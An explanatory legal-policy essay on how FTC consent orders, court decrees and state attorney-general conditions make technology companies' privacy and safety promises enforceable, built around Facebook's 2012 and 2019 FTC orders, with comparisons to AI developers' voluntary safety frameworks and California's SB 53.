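# Consent decrees, settlements and attorney-general conditions as binding safety obligations for technology companies

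## How a company's promise becomes an enforceable order

In the United States, regulators and courts can turn what a technology company says about privacy or safety into legal duties, with penalties for breaking them. Usually the company agrees to written terms to end an investigation or lawsuit, or to get an official's assent to a deal. The terms become a consent decree if a court adopts them as its judgment, or a consent order if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices deceptive business practices, issues them. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, also negotiate settlements and sometimes set conditions on transactions they could otherwise oppose. Facebook, now called Meta, has operated under FTC privacy orders since 2012. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions on the restructuring of OpenAI, the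 developer of ChatGPT.

Most of what AI developers promise about safety has no such backing. The promises usually appear in a safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. That version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a third version of what it described as a voluntary framework. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the pledge to pause was gone, and one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments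 … if competitors are blazing ahead."

That may be a good reason, but nobody outside the company had to accept it. Anthropic lists further revisions on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites another that took effect on 8 July, making five versions in under five months. Some of these changes may well be improvements, and the company publishes marked-up comparisons for most of them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several ways of governing AI, credits the leading developers with investing more in safety infrastructure than any law required. It also finds that they revise their commitments unilaterally and that no forum exists in which they must justify their safety decisions.

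A company under an order has to persuade the agency or the court before it can change the terms, however much it wants the change and however good its reasons are.

### Three routes from promise to duty

The most direct way to make a company's promise enforceable is through the law of deception. Federal law prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC (2025) defines deception, essentially, as saying, leaving out or doing something that matters to consumers and would probably mislead a reasonable one. The definition does not require intent to deceive. Suppose an AI developer tells its customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and then skips the tests on one. Even if no law required the tests, the company's statement was false, and the FTC can bring a case on that basis.

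Deception law applies only to statements that matter to consumers, and that is easier to show for a privacy setting than for a passage on bioweapons in a framework that mostly researchers and officials read. The law also covers false statements rather than changes of mind, so a developer that openly drops a commitment is probably not deceiving anyone from that day on.

A first offence also costs a company little. The FTC normally cannot obtain civil penalties for deceptive advertising alone, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *What Can You Buy for $51,744*, though it can if the company has violated an FTC rule or consent order. The agency used to seek compensation for consumers directly in court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, but the Supreme Court's AMG ruling ended that, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*, a law-firm note. The FTC can still seek compensation after it has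 issued an administrative order, but it must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The agency's main gain from a first case is therefore the order itself, which turns a general ban on deceiving people into a specific list of duties for one company and exposes that company to civil penalties for each breach.

An official who can block or delay a transaction can demand conditions on it without showing that the company lied or hurt anyone. In federal merger review, for example, the parties to a large merger must by law notify the government and wait before closing, and the FTC can ask a court to block the deal. Delay costs money, so companies have a reason to offer terms. State attorneys general have comparable leverage when a charity reorganises, because they supervise charitable assets. Delaware and California used it to set terms for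 OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls. The leverage is greatest just before the deal closes, because afterwards the official has only the written terms and the office's existing powers.

Binding duties can also come from an ordinary lawsuit over harm. A government or a group of private plaintiffs alleges that a product injured people or broke a statute, the company denies it, and both sides settle to avoid a trial. The duties in the settlement need not match anything the company promised, and they can go beyond what the plaintiffs could have won at trial.

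### Part contract, part judgment

A settlement can go further than a verdict, as the Supreme Court explained in 1986 in *Firefighters v. Cleveland*, which lawyers usually cite as Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland. Cleveland had settled a discrimination case by agreeing to a decree that took race into account in promotions. The firefighters' union argued that the civil rights statute would not have let a judge order such relief after a trial, so a judge could not approve it in a decree either. The Court rejected this argument.

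The U.S. Supreme Court has held that consent decrees "have attributes both of contracts and of judicial decrees". The duties in a decree come from the parties' agreement, not from the statute behind the complaint, so a company can accept terms that a judge could not impose. The decree must still resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, stay within the general scope of the case, and further the aims of the law that the plaintiffs invoked. It cannot authorise anything unlawful. Within these limits, a technology company can agree to outside audits or to numerical targets for an algorithm, even if no statute mentions them.

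The contractual side of a consent decree has a drawback for regulators. Quoting an earlier case, the Court observed that the parties have purposes, generally opposed ones, but the decree itself does not. Its text reflects as much of each side's purpose as that side had the bargaining power and skill to secure. An official who later complains that a company followed the wording but defeated the kind of protection the official wanted is therefore in a weak position, so the drafting matters a great deal.

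A consent decree gets its force from being a court judgment as well as a contract. A party that disobeys it can be held in contempt of court. In some circumstances, the court can also change the terms over a party's objection. Parties often prefer a decree to a private contract. A brief that the Court quoted gives some reasons: enforcement requires proof of fewer facts than a suit on an ordinary contract, the judge has more flexible tools, and disputes about meaning go back to the court that entered the decree.

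An FTC consent order has the same double character. The Court took its phrase about contracts and decrees from its 1975 ruling in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co*, a case about penalties for breaching an FTC order. But no judge signs an FTC consent order, so the government has to sue in federal court to enforce it. The judge can then impose civil penalties and issue an injunction, and the company risks contempt only if it disobeys the judge.

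If a judge enters a state's settlement with a company as a judgment, the state can ask that judge to hold the company in contempt for violating it. If the settlement remains a private agreement, the state has to sue for breach of contract.

A memorandum of understanding, such as the one OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, appears weaker still. It records what the two sides have agreed, and its legal force depends on its wording. Delaware's Statement of No Objection is an official's conditional decision not to oppose a transaction, and it does not take the form of an agreement. In both cases, the attorney general could still go to court using the office's existing powers. It is far from obvious how much leverage this provides once the company has completed its restructuring, and the company cannot be held in contempt until a judge has issued an order.

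### What a breach costs

Under section 45(l) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018), a company that violates a final FTC order owes up to $10,000 for each violation, which the Attorney General of the United States can recover in a civil suit. If the violation is a continuing failure to obey, each day counts as a separate offence.

Congress set the $10,000 figure in 1973, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $53,088, the amount in force since January 2025 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). Agencies normally raise their penalties every year, but a government shutdown left statisticians without the October 2025 price data that the formula needs, so Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

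Now return to the developer that skipped its tests. Say that it settled, that the FTC's order requires it to maintain a testing programme, and that it lets the programme lapse for a year. That is one failure, continuing for 365 days:

365 × $53,088 = $19,377,120

About $19.4 million is a large sum for a small company, but it is a tolerable expense for one with billions in revenue, and possibly less than the testing would have cost.

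Suppose instead that the order forbids the developer to misrepresent its testing to any user, and a court counts one violation for each user who received the false statement. With 365 users, the maximum is the same $19.4 million. With 10,000 it is about $531 million, and with a million it is about $53 billion. The conduct may be almost identical in the two cases, but the maximums differ because the court counts violations by a different unit.

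The district court in *United States v. Reader's Digest* held that the number of violations depends on the penalty statute and the language of the consent order, read together. Daily counting suits a breach that continues until the company acts to end it. In *FTC v. Consolidated Foods Corporation*, a case under a parallel clause in antitrust law, the court contrasted that kind of breach with illegal discounts, where a court should count each sale because the act is complete when the transaction ends. Daily penalties exist because a company could too easily absorb a single fine. In *United States v. Papercraft Corporation* (1975), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania quoted a congressional committee's worry that, without them, a company could pay $5,000 and then ignore an order dissolving an unlawful merger.

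The theoretical maximum is a poor guide to what companies pay, however. Reader's Digest sent promotional mailings that breached a consent order, and the trial judge counted every letter as a violation, 17,940,521 in all, as the Third Circuit recounts in *United States v. Reader's Digest Association Inc*. Even at $5,000 each, the maximum for breaches before November 1973, the total would have approached $90 billion. The judge imposed $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter. Courts also have discretion when they count violations by the day. In a later case that LexBlog describes, the court calculated a maximum of $12,544,000, based on 784 days at the then limit of $16,000 a day. It awarded $3,528,000, or $4,500 a day, even though it found that the defendants had knowingly broken the order.

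The formula sets the maximum penalty, and a judge chooses a lower amount, often much lower. For a mass-market product, the maximum can be so high that it is no longer a useful prediction of the penalty, and the parties use it as a bargaining position instead. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 came from such a negotiation.

### The life of an order

An FTC case usually starts in private. When the agency's staff suspect deception, they send a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request that can cover documents, testimony and written answers. The company can ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

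Once the Commission has "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, it can issue a complaint. If the company contests it, the case goes to trial before an administrative law judge, then on appeal to the full Commission and perhaps to a federal appeals court. If the company settles, it signs a consent agreement without admitting liability and gives up its right to court review of the order. The two sides make most of the real decisions while negotiating the settlement, including what the company must do, how much an outsider gets to see and, judging by the penalty arithmetic, the wording that will later determine how many violations there are.

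The Commission then publishes the proposed order for public comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it final. A consent decree instead goes to a judge, who can refuse to approve it but cannot impose a different consent decree on a party that has not agreed to it.

The compliance period then lasts for years and attracts much less attention. The company files reports on what it has done. Many privacy and security orders also require an assessor, an outside firm that examines the compliance programme and reports on it. The company pays the assessor, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. Some settlements use a monitor, who oversees compliance on behalf of the regulator or court and usually has wider access. Without an assessor or monitor, the regulator depends heavily on the company's own reports, and on journalists and whistleblowers.

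If the regulator concludes that the company has broken the order, the government must prove that the order was in force and that the company did not comply with it. It no longer has to prove that the original conduct was deceptive. The company can contest either point in court, as well as the number of violations. Many of these disputes end in another settlement, sometimes with a stricter order.

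An order can change even when nobody has broken it. A company may ask the FTC to loosen or cancel the terms, and under the U.S. Code the Commission has 120 days to decide. The Commission can also reopen an order on its own initiative, to tighten it or to release the company from it. Courts can also change decrees, under their own legal tests. In one case that the U.S. Supreme Court discussed in its Cleveland ruling, a decree prohibited a railroad and its unions from setting up a union shop, a workplace where employees have to join the union. Congress later made union shops legal in the industry, and the Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have changed the decree to match.

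Unless someone intervenes, FTC consumer-protection orders have traditionally expired after twenty years, a long time in software. An order that took effect in 2012 on those terms would bind the company until 2032, however much its products had changed. The duties remain in force after the executives who agreed to them have left and the news coverage has faded, but they also outlast the technology the drafters had in mind.

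### What an order would add to California's SB 53

Some safety frameworks are now legally binding. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, comply with it and make no materially false statements about their compliance. A developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only the state's attorney general can bring. The developer still writes the framework and can change it, but must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days.

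*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but the law did not require the company to ask anyone first. An order would take away a company's power to rewrite its promise on its own. If the pledge had been a term of an FTC consent order, Anthropic would have had to take its argument about competitors to the Commission and wait for an answer.

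The penalties also differ. SB 53 has no clause that makes each day of a continuing failure a new offence, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework remains legally unclear. On one reading, a developer that ignored its testing commitments for a year would owe California at most $1 million, while the same lapse under an FTC order could cost it $19.4 million.

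## Facebook's 2012 privacy order and how it was broken

Facebook came under an FTC consent order in August 2012 and, by the government's account, was breaking it by December. The case arose from changes Facebook made to its privacy settings in late 2009. In December 2009 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, and several other organisations, including the American Library Association, complained to the FTC, as EPIC recounts in *FTC Facebook Settlement*. In November 2011 the FTC announced an eight-count complaint and a proposed settlement, and it made the order final after a public comment period. Facebook denied the allegations but accepted the terms.

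### What Facebook had told its users

Facebook told users on its privacy pages that they could control who saw their profile, and it offered settings such as "Only Friends". But at the time, when someone installed another company's game, quiz or other app on Facebook, the app could also collect information about that person's friends, including friends who had chosen "Only Friends" and had never used the app. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012), this information included birthdays, marital status, employers, photos and videos. Facebook had a page where users could block their friends' apps, but the text beside the link to it referred to applications "you use", so people who used none had little reason to click.

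The FTC made this its first count, and nearly the same conduct came back in the government's 2019 case.

The next two counts concerned December 2009, when Facebook began treating some information, including friend lists and profile pictures, as public regardless of users' settings. Every user had to click through a notice that promised "more control". About 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information, and Facebook overrode those choices. The FTC called the change deceptive because the notice did not make clear that it overrode users' choices, and unfair because Facebook applied it without informed consent to information users had already provided.

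The table matches these and the remaining allegations with the clauses of the order that answered them.

| What Facebook told users | What the FTC alleged | Clause in the 2012 order |
|---|---|---|
| They could limit their information to "Only Friends" | Apps that their friends used could still collect it | Part I: no misrepresenting users' control over their information, or third parties' access to it |
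| The December 2009 changes gave them "more control" | Facebook made private information public and overrode earlier choices | Part II: notice and express consent before sharing that exceeds a user's settings |
| An app would get only the information it needed to work | A television quiz could get a user's relationship status and links to all their photos | Part I: no misrepresenting third parties' access |
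| Facebook did not share their information with advertisers | Advertisers received the ID of users who clicked on their ads | Part I: no misrepresenting third parties' access |
| "Verified" apps had passed a detailed review | Facebook charged developers up to $375 but checked the apps' security no more than any other app's | Part I: no misrepresenting the steps taken to verify a third party's protections |
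| Nobody could see the contents of a deactivated or deleted account | Anyone with the web address of a photo or video could still open it | Part I: no misrepresenting such access. Part III: an end to third-party access within 30 days of deletion |
| Facebook complied with Safe Harbor, a scheme for transferring data from the EU to the US | It did not follow the scheme's rules on notice and choice | Part I: no misrepresenting participation in privacy programmes |

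### What the order required

Part I was the broadest clause in the order, which appears in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions, Volume 154* (2012). It prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting, "in any manner, expressly or by implication", how far it protected the privacy or security of people's information. Part I did not limit what Facebook could collect or share, as long as it described its practices truthfully.

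Part II required Facebook to notify users prominently, outside the privacy policy, and obtain their express consent before sharing their restricted information with a third party in a way that materially exceeded their settings. Part III covered deletion, with exceptions for legal duties, fraud prevention and copies that other users had posted.

Parts IV and V did not correspond to any single count of the complaint. Part IV required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme, with named staff in charge, a written assessment of foreseeable risks, and regularly tested controls to address them. Part V required an outside assessor to report on the programme every two years. Facebook also had to keep for five years any internal document that cast doubt on its compliance, and produce it if the FTC asked. The order would last twenty years, until July 2032, but the term would restart if the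 government sued over a breach, unless the suit failed.

The FTC commissioners disagreed about whether the order covered apps. J. Thomas Rosch, who dissented, gave the example of a newspaper's app whose users could choose to share what they read with "only me", though other people using the app could still see it. Rosch wanted the order to cover such deception explicitly, in case Facebook later argued that the company was responsible only for its own conduct. The majority replied that Part I already made Facebook liable when an app's conduct contradicted Facebook's promises about it. They added that they would monitor compliance closely and would not hesitate to seek penalties, then up to $16,000 per violation.

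Part II, the order's consent clause, had a more specific gap. Facebook did not need a user's consent if another user, who was authorised to see the information, initiated the sharing and the sharing did not materially exceed the first user's settings. If a woman showed her birthday only to friends, and one of them installed an app that sent birthday reminders, Facebook could argue that the friend had initiated the sharing. It could also argue that the sharing did not exceed the woman's settings, because the separate setting for friends' apps was on by default and she had never switched it off. A judge might well have rejected this argument, but the clause left room for a dispute over the same kind of sharing that the FTC's first count was about.

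### How the assessments worked

Facebook chose the assessor and paid for the work. The FTC's associate director for enforcement had to approve the choice and had sole discretion to refuse it. The Daily Herald reported that Facebook picked the accounting firm PwC. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment, which covered 180 days. It had to keep the later ones, which each covered two years, and hand them over within ten days if the agency asked.

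In a letter to FTC staff, Facebook (2015) explained that nine assertions defined its privacy programme and 61 controls supported them. An assertion is a statement by management that the programme achieves some aim, and a control is a procedure meant to make that statement true, such as background checks on new employees. PwC tested the controls and based its opinion on the results. It did not work from a detailed list of requirements written by the FTC.

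PwC did more than take Facebook's word, but Facebook's managers had written the assertions and designed the controls, so they largely determined what PwC would test. The order did set an outside standard, because the assessor had to explain how the controls met the requirements of Part IV. But Part IV required only reasonable measures against foreseeable risks, which left much to judgement. The order also required the assessor to certify in each assessment that the controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy, and it made no provision for an assessor who could not certify this.

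Under the order's definitions, Parts I to III applied to Facebook and its subsidiaries, but the clauses on the privacy programme and the assessments applied only to Facebook itself. PwC therefore left acquired companies that continued to operate independently out of its assessments, except where they used Facebook's own controls.

FTC staff noticed this and wrote in June 2015 and again in June 2017 to ask how far the assessments covered acquisitions. PwC addressed its 2015 reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", with the understanding that Facebook would forward it, but also offered to speak to the staff directly. Facebook added a control for the risks of acquisitions during 2015, so the staff's questions may have had some effect. But the replies suggest that the staff did not ask in either letter about outside apps, the subject of the first count in the original complaint.

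The public could read very little of this. EPIC had urged the FTC to make the privacy reports public, but the order did not require this. In March 2018 EPIC (2018) filed a freedom-of-information request for the assessments and then obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 one. The Daily Herald found that the redactions in the 54-page document hid exactly what PwC had studied.

### PwC's 2017 assessment and Cambridge Analytica

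PwC's assessment for 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017 was favourable. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes PwC's opinion that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" and had been throughout the period. PwC wrote that this opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". It dated the report 12 April 2017, the last day the order allowed.

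By then Facebook had known for more than a year that a developer, Aleksandr Kogan, had passed on the data of a very large number of its users. Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had built a personality quiz that ran on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, and through them the app collected information about tens of millions of their friends. This happened in 2014, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). Facebook's systems then still let an app collect friends' data, although its rules restricted what developers could do with it afterwards. Kogan supplied the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign.

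On 11 December 2015, The Guardian reported that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using psychological profiles based on data harvested from Facebook users. Facebook learned of the data transfer from this reporting, removed Kogan's app and asked for the data to be deleted. It did not tell the affected users or ban Cambridge Analytica until spring 2018, according to MediaPost.

In March 2018 The Observer and The New York Times published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee. The Times reported that copies of the data still existed. Early reports said more than 50 million people were affected. In April Facebook raised the figure to as many as 87 million, the number given in The Express Tribune's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period*. Facebook (2018) told German parliamentary committees that on 10 April it began offering rewards to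 people with proof that an app had passed on users' data to be sold or misused.

PwC's favourable assessment overlapped with the scandal less than many headlines implied. Kogan's app collected the data in 2014, during the previous assessment period, but Facebook discovered the transfer and responded to it between 2015 and 2017, the period this assessment covered. The incident was still relevant because Facebook relied heavily on punishing developers who broke its rules, and this was a very large case for PwC to examine. 9to5Mac pointed out that it was not clear whether Facebook had told PwC about the incident or was required to.

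### The violations that the government alleged in 2019

The FTC opened an investigation in 2018, according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, and in July 2019 the government sued Facebook in federal court. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) contains five counts of breaking the 2012 order:

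1. From December 2012 to April 2014, Facebook led users to believe that its privacy settings limited who received their information, although their friends' apps could still collect it.
2. In April 2014 it announced that apps would no longer be able to collect friends' data, but it gave existing apps at least another year.
3. After April 2015 it privately let more than two dozen developers go on collecting friends' data, some of them until 2018.
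4. It failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, because it granted developers access without proper screening and enforced its rules inconsistently.
5. In April 2018 it implied that users had to turn facial recognition on, when the feature was on by default for about 60 million of them.

A sixth count concerned phone numbers that users gave Facebook for account security and that the company also used to target advertising. The government charged this as a new deception under the FTC Act rather than a breach of the order.

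The evidence for the first count had been visible on Facebook's settings page. Around the time of the settlement, Facebook added a warning there that people could share their friends' information with others, "including apps". It removed the warning from its desktop site about four months after the order took effect, and from mobile in March 2013, although the sharing continued.

By August 2013 Facebook had decided to end developers' access to friends' data, reasoning in an internal document that users should not "act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. The next month, Facebook examined a set of apps and found that one had made more than 450 million requests for data, roughly 33 times its number of monthly users. An employee commented, "We are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason." General access to friends' data still continued until April 2015.

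The government also alleged that money influenced which apps kept access to data. In 2013, Facebook considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking bigger spenders only to confirm that they needed the data. When developers broke its rules, how severely and quickly it responded depended partly on their financial value to the company. Facebook did not tell PwC about this practice, and none of the assessments mentioned it. The company also had not kept track of the data it gave out, and when it investigated in 2018, it could not establish where most of the data had gone.

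Cambridge Analytica does not appear in the government's account of these violations. The scandal led to scrutiny of Facebook, but the case was based on what Facebook had told its users and how it had treated developers in general. The government also did not allege any violation of Part II, the consent clause. It gave no reason, but a violation would have been harder to prove because of the exception for sharing initiated by another user.

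Facebook settled the allegations without a trial, paying a $5 billion penalty and accepting a stricter order. In 2023 the FTC alleged further breaches of the 2012 order. The FTC said Facebook had misrepresented how much information apps could still receive about people who had not used them for 90 days, and had let children on Messenger Kids communicate with contacts their parents had not approved. The company disputed the FTC's findings.

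### Assessments and audits

When the FTC approved the order in 2012, it announced that Facebook would have to submit to "privacy audits", but the order itself used the word "assessments". According to an article by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an audit measures compliance against criteria fixed in advance, while an assessment certifies that a company meets a standard it has set for itself. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, said FTC staff should not confuse the two in public, Gizmodo Australia reported.

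The terminology is not settled. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, classed an attestation, the kind of report the FTC was receiving, as a type of audit that relies on the company's assertions. Megan Gray, who had worked at the FTC, was more concerned with the reports' content. According to IAPP's summary of the paper, Gray urged the agency to reject vague reporting that companies had selected for themselves. Gray wanted the FTC to stop relying on corporate attestations altogether or, failing that, to specify what assessors must cover, including a map of how consumers' data moves through the company and an analysis of any violations of the order during the period.

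Bob Gellman, a privacy consultant, had similarly warned the FTC in comments on its order against Uber that an assessment could be worthless if the company had too much control over it. According to the IAPP article, research by Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, confirmed this fear.

PwC has a good defence, however. The order required an opinion on whether a programme gave reasonable assurance, which is much less than a guarantee that nobody misused data. Facebook had more than 36 million outside apps in 2012, and no accounting firm could have followed every transfer from them, let alone one between Kogan and Cambridge Analytica that took place outside Facebook's systems. A reasonable privacy programme can still fail to stop a dishonest developer, and an assessor can easily miss a practice that its client does not disclose.

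I find no fault with that defence as far as Kogan's original transfer is concerned.

It works less well for the privacy programme as a whole. Facebook did little to screen apps in advance and relied mainly on enforcing its rules afterwards. An assessor could have tested that enforcement by comparing how Facebook treated a sample of developers who had broken the rules. This would have taken far less work than auditing every data flow, and it might have shown that lucrative developers got better treatment. If PwC ran such a test, its reports did not include the result.

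### Wording, checking or enforcement

The order's wording was fairly effective. Part I was broad enough for the government to bring four of its five counts under it, including one on facial recognition, which the original complaint had not covered. The consent and assessment clauses were weaker, because the first made an exception for sharing by other users and the second let Facebook define much of what PwC tested.

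The eventual penalty was large, but the lawsuit came almost seven years after the order. Limited funding may partly explain the delay. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the FTC's funding had fallen by 5 percent since 2010, and William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to protect privacy "on the cheap".

But the government could not penalise violations it had not noticed, and the order failed mostly because PwC and the FTC did not check Facebook's compliance well enough. PwC was in the best position to find the private arrangements with developers and the uneven enforcement, which were hard to see from outside. The first violation was easier to see, and the FTC should have noticed it. Anyone with a Facebook account could see that the warning about apps had disappeared, and FTC staff could have built a simple app to confirm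 that it still received friends' data. The FTC could also have asked for internal documents that cast doubt on Facebook's compliance, which arguably included the findings of September 2013.

The FTC was also in contact with Facebook at the time. Emails the FTC released show that its staff had arranged to meet the company on 10 December 2015 to discuss new terms of service for WhatsApp, a messaging service Facebook owned. The Guardian published its article about the harvested data the next day, and the FTC did not open its investigation until 2018.

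## The 2019 settlement and its $5 billion penalty

The government sued Facebook on 24 July 2019 and announced a settlement the same day. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to accept a new privacy order with far more duties than the old one. The FTC commissioners had approved the deal 3–2, with Chairman Joe Simons, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson in favor and Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter against.

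### A court order with an FTC order attached

Civil penalties have to come from a court, but the FTC had issued the 2012 privacy order itself, so the settlement needed two documents. The first was the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). In it, Facebook accepted a $5 billion judgment without admitting or denying the allegations, payable within seven days from money its lawyers already held in escrow. Facebook also agreed that the FTC could reopen the 2012 case and replace the old terms with new ones. The second document, attached to the first, was the new FTC order, which contains nearly all of Facebook's duties under the settlement.

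Facebook's consent saved the FTC a good deal of time. Without it, the agency would have had to order the company to show cause why the terms should not change, and Facebook could have had a hearing and then appealed. The stipulated order gave the Department of Justice the same rights as the FTC to demand compliance documents and approve the assessor. The judge kept the power to interpret, modify and enforce the stipulated order. When the FTC proposed tightening the attached FTC order in 2023, the parties fought over whether the judge's power extended to that order too.

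Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement on 23 April 2020, nine months after the government requested approval. Kelly called Facebook's alleged violations "stunning", according to Mealey's (2020), a legal news service. He thought the case raised doubts about whether the laws on technology companies' use of personal data were adequate, but wrote that "those concerns are largely for Congress", as PYMNTS reported. He deferred to the government's choice of how to enforce the law. Kelly also warned that the court might not accept a similar deal again if new allegations arose, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook’s Record $5B FTC Settlement Wins Court Approval* (2020).

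### What the 2020 order added

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) took effect in late April 2020 and has the same renewable twenty-year term as the 2012 order. It keeps the 2012 ban on misrepresenting privacy protections almost unchanged. Most of the new provisions specify who inside Facebook must know about privacy risks and what they must write down.

The 2019 settlement required Facebook's board to create a privacy committee of independent directors, who could not be executives or employees. The 2012 order had required Facebook to put named staff in charge of its privacy programme, but gave the board no particular role. The committee meets at least four times a year. Management briefs it on compliance, and it must also meet the assessor every quarter without managers in the room. A second independent committee controls nominations to the board and to the privacy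 committee.

The FTC wanted to end what it called Mark Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions, so the order also makes committee members hard to dismiss. The FTC announced that only a supermajority of the board could remove them, but the clause Facebook had to put in its corporate charter requires two-thirds of the shareholders' voting power to remove a member for good-faith work on the committee. Zuckerberg held nearly 60 percent of the votes (Chopra, 2019, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*). He would have needed about a sixth of the other shareholders' votes to reach two-thirds.

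That is a real obstacle, but Zuckerberg, with 60 percent of the votes, could more easily decline to re-elect a director. The committee also cannot veto a product or any other management decision.

Under the old order, the staff who ran the privacy programme answered to the managers whose products they were supposed to question. The new order requires designated compliance officers, including the chief privacy officer for product. The privacy committee must approve their appointment, and only a majority of the committee can remove them. This protects their jobs but not their budgets or influence over product teams.

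The 2019 order requires Zuckerberg, as chief executive, and the compliance officers to certify every quarter that the privacy programme meets the order's requirements, and every year that Facebook complies with the order as a whole. No executive had to vouch for the promises Facebook made in 2012. Anyone who signs a false certification can face civil and criminal penalties.

Zuckerberg certifies only that the company complies in all material respects and that it has corrected or disclosed to the FTC every material breach it knows of. He may rely on personal knowledge, certifications from subordinates and summaries of the quarterly reports, so he could sign an inaccurate certificate in good faith if his staff hid a problem. The duty makes it harder for him to remain ignorant, because the summaries have to reach him, but a prosecutor would still have to show what he knew.

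The 2019 settlement requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and to record the decision. The 2012 order required Facebook to assess foreseeable risks but did not require each product to pass a check. If a change creates a material risk to privacy, Facebook must also write a fuller report, called a Privacy Review Statement. Completely new products, products aimed at children and products that use health data all count as material risks.

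The statement must describe the data involved, the risks and the safeguards. It must also list any other known safeguards that Facebook decided against and explain why, which could help an investigator. For example, if an engineer proposes that a new feature keep location data for a week and the company keeps it for a year, the order requires a record that the shorter period was an option and why Facebook rejected it. The compliance officers send all the statements to Zuckerberg and the assessor each quarter, and to the FTC if it asks.

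The 2012 order did not require Facebook to tell the FTC when it learned of Kogan's transfer of user data to Cambridge Analytica. Under the new order, Facebook must tell the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of confirming that an outside party obtained or used the data of at least 500 users in violation of Facebook's rules. It must then send updates every 30 days until it has dealt with the incident.

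The clause fits Kogan's conduct well, but it does not fit much of what the government alleged in 2019. Facebook privately allowed selected developers to keep collecting friends' data, so those developers were probably not breaking its rules. The 30 days also start only when Facebook confirms the incident, so the company has more time if it investigates slowly.

The FTC's much-publicized power to refuse Facebook's choice of assessor was not new, because the agency already had it under the 2012 order. The FTC also announced that it could remove an assessor, but the 2019 order is less direct. Under that order, the FTC approves the people who carry out each assessment, and Facebook can remove an assessor only if the privacy committee agrees.

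The new rules on evidence are a bigger change. Facebook's managers had largely determined what PwC tested. An assessor may no longer rely primarily on management's assertions, and must sign a statement confirming that it has not. Each report must identify gaps and weaknesses, list the evidence behind its findings and explain why that evidence is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, whereas it had previously not disclosed its treatment of lucrative developers. It must also send every assessment to the FTC, when before it could keep the later ones until the agency asked for them. The assessments now cover WhatsApp too, which closes part of the gap that FTC staff had noticed with acquired companies.

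Facebook must also obtain a yearly certification from each of those developers explaining why the developer needs each type of data, and cut off any that fail to provide it. When a developer breaks the rules, Facebook must base its response solely on the seriousness of the violation, the developer's conduct and the law, and can no longer consider how much the developer spends on advertising.

Other terms address specific allegations. Facebook may not use for advertising any phone numbers it collected for account security before the order, and it needs express consent before creating new facial-recognition templates for the users affected by the misleading 2018 policy. But the consent clause still has an exception for sharing that another user initiates, so Facebook could make the same argument about friends' apps under the 2020 order that it might have made under the 2012 one, at least in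 a dispute over consent. The broader ban on deception still applies.

### When software does the review

Pre-launch review is probably the part of the order that affects the most Facebook employees, and the order lets Facebook decide how to do it. In May 2025 NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk reviews, which staff had mostly done until then. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, get an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated issues. But according to NPR, the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including risks to young people.

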